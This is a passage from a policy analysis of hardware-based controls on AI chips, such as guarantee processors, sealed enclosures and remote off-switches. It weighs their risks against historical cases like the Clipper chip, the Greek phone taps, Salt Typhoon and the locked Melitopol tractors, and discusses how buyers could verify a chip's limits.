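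Relying on one processor also creates a single point of failure, as Ansari objects, but a single enclosed processor is easier to protect physically. Petrie's design instead uses thousands of security blocks. If someone found a flaw in a guarantee processor's software, the same attack might remove the restrictions on every chip in a country within days.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. A back door in one would then be useless without a matching one in the other. But either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree on command. Petrie and Aarne discuss having three processors decide by majority, which would prevent this as long as two of them were uncompromised.

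The enclosure may be harder to perfect than the processor. Petrie and Aarne think government attackers could probably open the best existing enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device. An AI chip also gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's walls without giving an attacker a way in.

Repairs are also difficult because, for security, nobody should reopen a sealed enclosure. If chip faults were as frequent per chip as those that interrupted the training of Llama 3, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have one about every 83 days. A restart would fix some of these faults, and spare chips could cover others. Smaller enclosures would lose fewer chips to each fault but would have to fit much more closely around the hardware.

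### Prototypes and older chips

The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Its ratings for the components ranged from 2 to 6 on engineers' nine-point readiness scale, and the target was at least 7. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne mentioned one existing prototype, which monitors a chip's power use from outside. Its readings are hard to fake without altering the hardware. This external monitor is still far from a sealed processor that reads the chip's data and enforces rules.

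Dalrymple divides the remaining work into six smaller problems and says not all of them are solved. In 2026, Ansari still rated a separate rule-checking processor as "requires R&D". Secret or commercial projects may have gone further, but these sources describe no tested system that governments could buy.

Petrie and Aarne propose a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million. They think deployment could follow in two to four years if the results fit easily into existing hardware, either as new firmware or as parts added to chips already in use. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for new chip designs.

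Older chips would remain a gap in either case. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that they will run for years with few or no guarantees, and treats flexHEG as one layer of protection among several. Aarne and Petrie propose registering these chips, inspecting them and adding guarantee processors to some. Ansari suggests using the counters already on today's chips for regulation within one country, where companies are likely to cooperate, and saving enclosed guarantee processors for agreements between countries that distrust each other. Those countries also have the most reason to fear that a majority of signers could be coerced.

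## Remote access built into other equipment

No one has shown that today's AI chips can be shut down remotely, so there is no record of people misusing that power. Telephones and farm machinery provide some evidence instead. Both have come with features that let someone other than the user listen in or take control, and outsiders have sometimes gained access to those features.

### The Clipper chip

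In 1992 the American telephone company AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls well enough to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the US government worried criminals would buy it, and that the National Security Agency hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip. The chip encrypted calls but left the government a way to decrypt them. AT&T agreed to use it, and the government agreed to buy many of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each.

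According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), each device would have two secret keys, held in separate databases. Investigators would need both keys and legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order, so one corrupt keyholder could not expose anyone's calls. A keyholder could block a wiretap by refusing to cooperate, but the phone would keep working, whereas an AI chip that needs an operating licence stops if the issuer refuses to renew it. In 1994, the government chose two of its own agencies as keyholders, a division of the Treasury and the standards agency NIST. The White House had called the keyholders independent, but both agencies answered to the same president.

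Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, experimented with a device related to Clipper that the NSA had given him. He found that a user could keep the strong encryption and make the government's access useless. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* quotes his finding that these methods did not let an attacker read encrypted messages. As a keyholder, NIST had an interest in defending Clipper, but Blaze's later account agrees. Nvidia's August 2025 statement on backdoors nevertheless suggests a danger to callers, citing "fundamental flaws" that might have let "malicious parties" tamper with the system.

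AT&T was the only company that built a full product around the system, and by the end of the 1990s the government had given up on it. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw, because a growing database of keys would have been a very attractive target for eavesdroppers, and because software was making encryption almost free while Clipper required a special chip. Neither he nor NIST reports that anyone stole or misused the keys. But Clipper had so few users that its record is weak evidence of how safe the keys would have been in wide use.

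AT&T's original device was the narrower design, since it had no government keys to steal. It could hinder the police, but Blaze found little sign of this once encryption without government keys had spread. Investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 American wiretaps in 2010, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could often find an unencrypted copy on a computer. A regulator without an off-switch has no such easy substitute when smuggled chips are running in a country that won't cooperate.

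### Phone taps on the Greek government

Between August 2004 and March 2005, intruders tapped the mobile phones of about 100 Vodafone Greece customers. The company's telephone exchanges contained a function for copying suspects' calls to the police, and the intruders used it to copy the victims' calls to their own phones. The victims included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstruct the case in *The Athens Affair*, partly from testimony to the Greek parliament.

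Vodafone had not bought the interception option, but a general software upgrade in early 2003 from its Swedish supplier, Ericsson, included the part that copies calls. The upgrade did not include the program that operators normally use to set up taps. That program keeps a list of requests, which auditors can compare with the taps that are running. Vodafone therefore had the means to tap calls without one of the usual safeguards.

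In January 2005, a change to the intruders' software stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson investigated the fault and found the taps. Vodafone removed the software before the police could trace the listeners, and some of the records that might have identified them were later lost. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006, but by July 2007 nobody had established who was responsible.

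On his website, Spinellis relays the lessons two American security researchers drew from the case. Blaze saw it as evidence that built-in interception functions become attractive targets. Steven Bellovin agreed, and stressed the need for good logs and sound procedures.

Without the unwanted function in the exchange, the intruders would have had no ready-made tapping tool. They might still have built one from scratch, because they could rewrite the exchange's software and were skilled enough to add about 6,500 lines of their own. A narrow rule in an AI chip's firmware is similarly weak against anyone who can sign new firmware.

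### The break-ins at American phone companies

A law known as CALEA requires American phone companies to help the police carry out wiretaps. It also forbids interception without lawful authority, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy campaign group. In 2024, investigators discovered that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to China, had broken into several of these companies. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) puts the number at nine or more, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The hackers targeted the phones of leading politicians, among them Donald Trump, who was then running for president.

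In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people. The hackers had also copied information that police had requested under court orders. A foreign spy agency could use such information to learn which of its people were under investigation.

It is less clear how much the wiretap systems contributed to the hack. EPIC claims that the hackers succeeded by exploiting them, but a senior FBI official quoted in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) described them as one of several targets. The official's account fits the theft of call records better, because phone companies keep those for their own purposes, such as billing. Without wiretap systems, the hackers could still have stolen the call records, though they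 would have found less information about police investigations.

The networks also had weaknesses unrelated to wiretaps. According to Gallagher, a report that CISA commissioned in 2022 found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require better security and prevent the break-ins. That is uncertain, since two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the reported weaknesses for reconnaissance but not to get in. Still, an agency that oversees AI chips might also be tempted to hide weaknesses in its own system.

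Intruders have reached the government's systems too. In March 2026, Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026) reported in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* a suspected breach of a network that the FBI uses to manage wiretaps and intelligence warrants. They could not establish whether it was connected to Salt Typhoon. In April, the FBI confirmed that it had classified an intrusion into one of its surveillance systems as a "major incident", according to *FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026). A government register of AI chips would be a similar target, because it would show who owned large clusters and where they were.

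EPIC also reports that after the 2024 break-ins, the FBI advised Americans to switch from ordinary text messages to end-to-end encryption, which phone companies can't decrypt. Thirty years earlier, the government had promoted Clipper because it feared what criminals would do with encryption it couldn't decrypt.

### The stolen tractors of Melitopol

In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a John Deere dealership. They took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, according to CNN, which relied on one unnamed contact for most of the details. Some of the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves couldn't start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. The German broadcaster DW reported that Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer of some of the stolen equipment, had confirmed the remote locking. The Washington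 Times (2022) credited the dealership with locking the machines.

Most observers welcomed this use of remote control, and a narrower design would have done less good. The machines also had satellite tracking, which followed them to a village near Grozny. With tracking alone, the dealership would have known where its harvesters were, but the thieves could have used them and no Ukrainian court could have got them back. The lock was still only a partial remedy, since the thieves could sell the machines for parts and had apparently found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock.

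If the dealership did lock the machines, it was protecting its own property. A cloud company could use a similar lock on chips stolen from its data centre, with no regulator involved. But an owner's lock would not stop most chip smuggling, because the smuggler has usually bought the chips and would control the lock. Stopping a smuggler requires a lock that someone else controls, and whoever controls it could also lock a lawful owner's chips. A manufacturer with that power over tractors could ruin a harvest by locking them at the wrong time of year, or a government could force it to do so.

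### How often remote access reaches the wrong hands

Most telecommunications equipment has interception functions, according to *Government communication illegally wiretapped in Greece*, an account from the European digital-rights group EDRi. Intruders misused a police interception function in Greece and reached police information in the United States. We can't tell from these cases how common such failures are without also counting the systems that stayed safe.

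Any rough estimate of the risk of a breach depends heavily on how many breaches stay secret. Suppose 500 phone companies have each had interception systems for 20 years, or 10,000 company-years in total. Ten breaches are known, at Vodafone Greece and nine American companies, which is a rate of 0.1% per company per year. Over a chip's five-year life, that is a risk of 0.5%. If only one breach in 20 ever becomes public, the rate rises to 2% a year and the five-year risk to almost 10%, the chance of capture assumed earlier for each issuer of operating licences. The number of companies and the share of hidden breaches are both guesses, so the calculation doesn't show whether 10% was too high or too low.

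Many cases probably stay hidden. The Greek taps ran for about seven months and were discovered only because the intruders made a mistake, whereas people who lock stolen tractors have good reason to tell the press.

The equipment also differs from AI chips in ways that affect the risk:

| Case | Closest mechanism for AI chips | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper | Keys divided among several issuers | A missing key blocked a wiretap but never stopped the phone |
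| Greek phone taps | A hidden or unused function in firmware | Victims could not notice a tap, but an owner would notice a shutdown at once |
| US phone companies | Open queries about a chip's work, or a register of owners | The systems held private information about individuals as well as businesses |
| Melitopol tractors | An off-switch | The dealership may have locked its own machines |

Phone companies run large, old networks that many employees and suppliers need to access every day. The holder of a key for AI chips could keep it offline in a vault and use it rarely, which should make theft harder. But a key that could stop millions of chips would attract more capable thieves than the average phone company does.

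The four cases are mainly evidence about break-ins. None clearly involves an official who abused lawful access to help a friend or hurt a rival, so they are of little use for judging the risk of favouritism.

### Nvidia's dispute with China

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about the H20, which the US government had recently let the company sell in China again. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulator was concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" functions. American legislators had proposed the Chip Security Act two months earlier, so the concern was reasonable even if the H20 had no such functions.

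Nvidia replied within days, in English and Chinese, that a built-in control is a single point of failure and would help hackers. It compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving. Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers, but the Greek and American break-ins support its warning that outsiders may gain access.

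The objection applies most strongly to operating licences and other controls that depend on a key or a command. It hardly applies to a fixed limit such as the A800's slow links, which has no control that a hacker could operate. Nvidia's example, Clipper, also involved access through government-held keys.

Nvidia accepts software that customers use with their knowledge and consent, and gives the example of optional, user-controlled features for finding or wiping a lost phone. The lock in Melitopol would meet this standard if the dealership operated it. Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence software met it less clearly after November 2026, when the company began requiring some customers to use it.

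Supporters of location checks, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, reply that reporting a chip's position is different from switching it off. That addresses the comparison with a parking brake but not every concern about access, because the intruders in Greece and the United States did their damage just by collecting information. A chip's location reveals much less than a phone call, but a foreign military or a company hiding its plans from competitors might still object to sharing it.

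### How a buyer could check that a mechanism is narrow

The limits of a narrow mechanism protect the buyer, but the buyer can't confirm them by looking at the chip. Suppose a company wants to buy 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, for a total of $300 million. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will use a hidden off-switch to make them all worthless, its expected loss is $15 million. An inspection that lowered the chance to 1% would be worth up to $12 million. Without a credible inspection, buyers will trust a chip with a truly narrow mechanism no more than one with a secret off-switch, so sellers have less reason to build the narrow one.

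Removing every official control would not solve this problem, because a buyer who fears secret access has to check ordinary chips too. China's regulator, for example, questioned Nvidia about a chip sold without any announced tracking function or off-switch.

The Clipper programme showed the weakness of partial openness. The government kept the encryption method secret but invited outside experts to examine it. Many researchers remained suspicious, and the NSA published the method only in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. The flaw that Blaze discovered was in the part meant to guarantee government access, so a review of the encryption method alone would have missed it. He found it by experimenting with a working device and was free to publish the result.

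For AI chips, different checks would reveal different things:

- **Published designs** would let experts see whether a link-speed limit has any input that could change it, or whether location software can do anything besides reply. They would not prove that the factory followed the design.
- **Published firmware code** would let a buyer produce the same firmware independently and compare its hash with that of the installed version. A match would rule out extra commands in that version if the chip reported its hash honestly, but a later update could add them.
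- **Tests of the finished chip** could measure its link speed and show whether it keeps working without outside messages.
- **Records of network traffic** would show whether the chip answers a location check with anything besides its signature. Some signature methods leave room to hide a little extra information, so the design should use one that allows only a single valid signature for each message.
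- **Physical examination** could compare the wiring of sample chips with the published design, although it would destroy them.

A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) says that in a data centre that blocks remote connections, remote-management technology would either do nothing or disable the chip. Testing a chip offline is therefore useful, because one that runs for a year can't depend on weekly permission. It could still contain a timer set for the second year, or an off-switch triggered by a secret number hidden in ordinary data. If that number were 128 bits long, a tester would have practically no chance of guessing it.

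Confirming that a chip has a particular limit is much easier than proving that it has no other control. A buyer can confirm in minutes that a chip's links are slow, but to rule out a hidden off-switch, inspectors would have to account for everything else on the chip. The switch could be very small, since even a complete licence-checking block from Petrie's design would use only one two-millionth of an H100's transistors.

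Nvidia and its buyers would also have to agree on who inspects the chips. Nvidia calls for "independent validation" of security, but a Chinese buyer would probably distrust a laboratory chosen by Washington, and Nvidia would be reluctant to give its full designs to one chosen by Beijing. They could use a laboratory that both accept, under a contract that protects trade secrets. The buyer could pick the sample chips from its own delivery, so that the manufacturer couldn't send clean chips to the laboratory and altered ones to the buyer.
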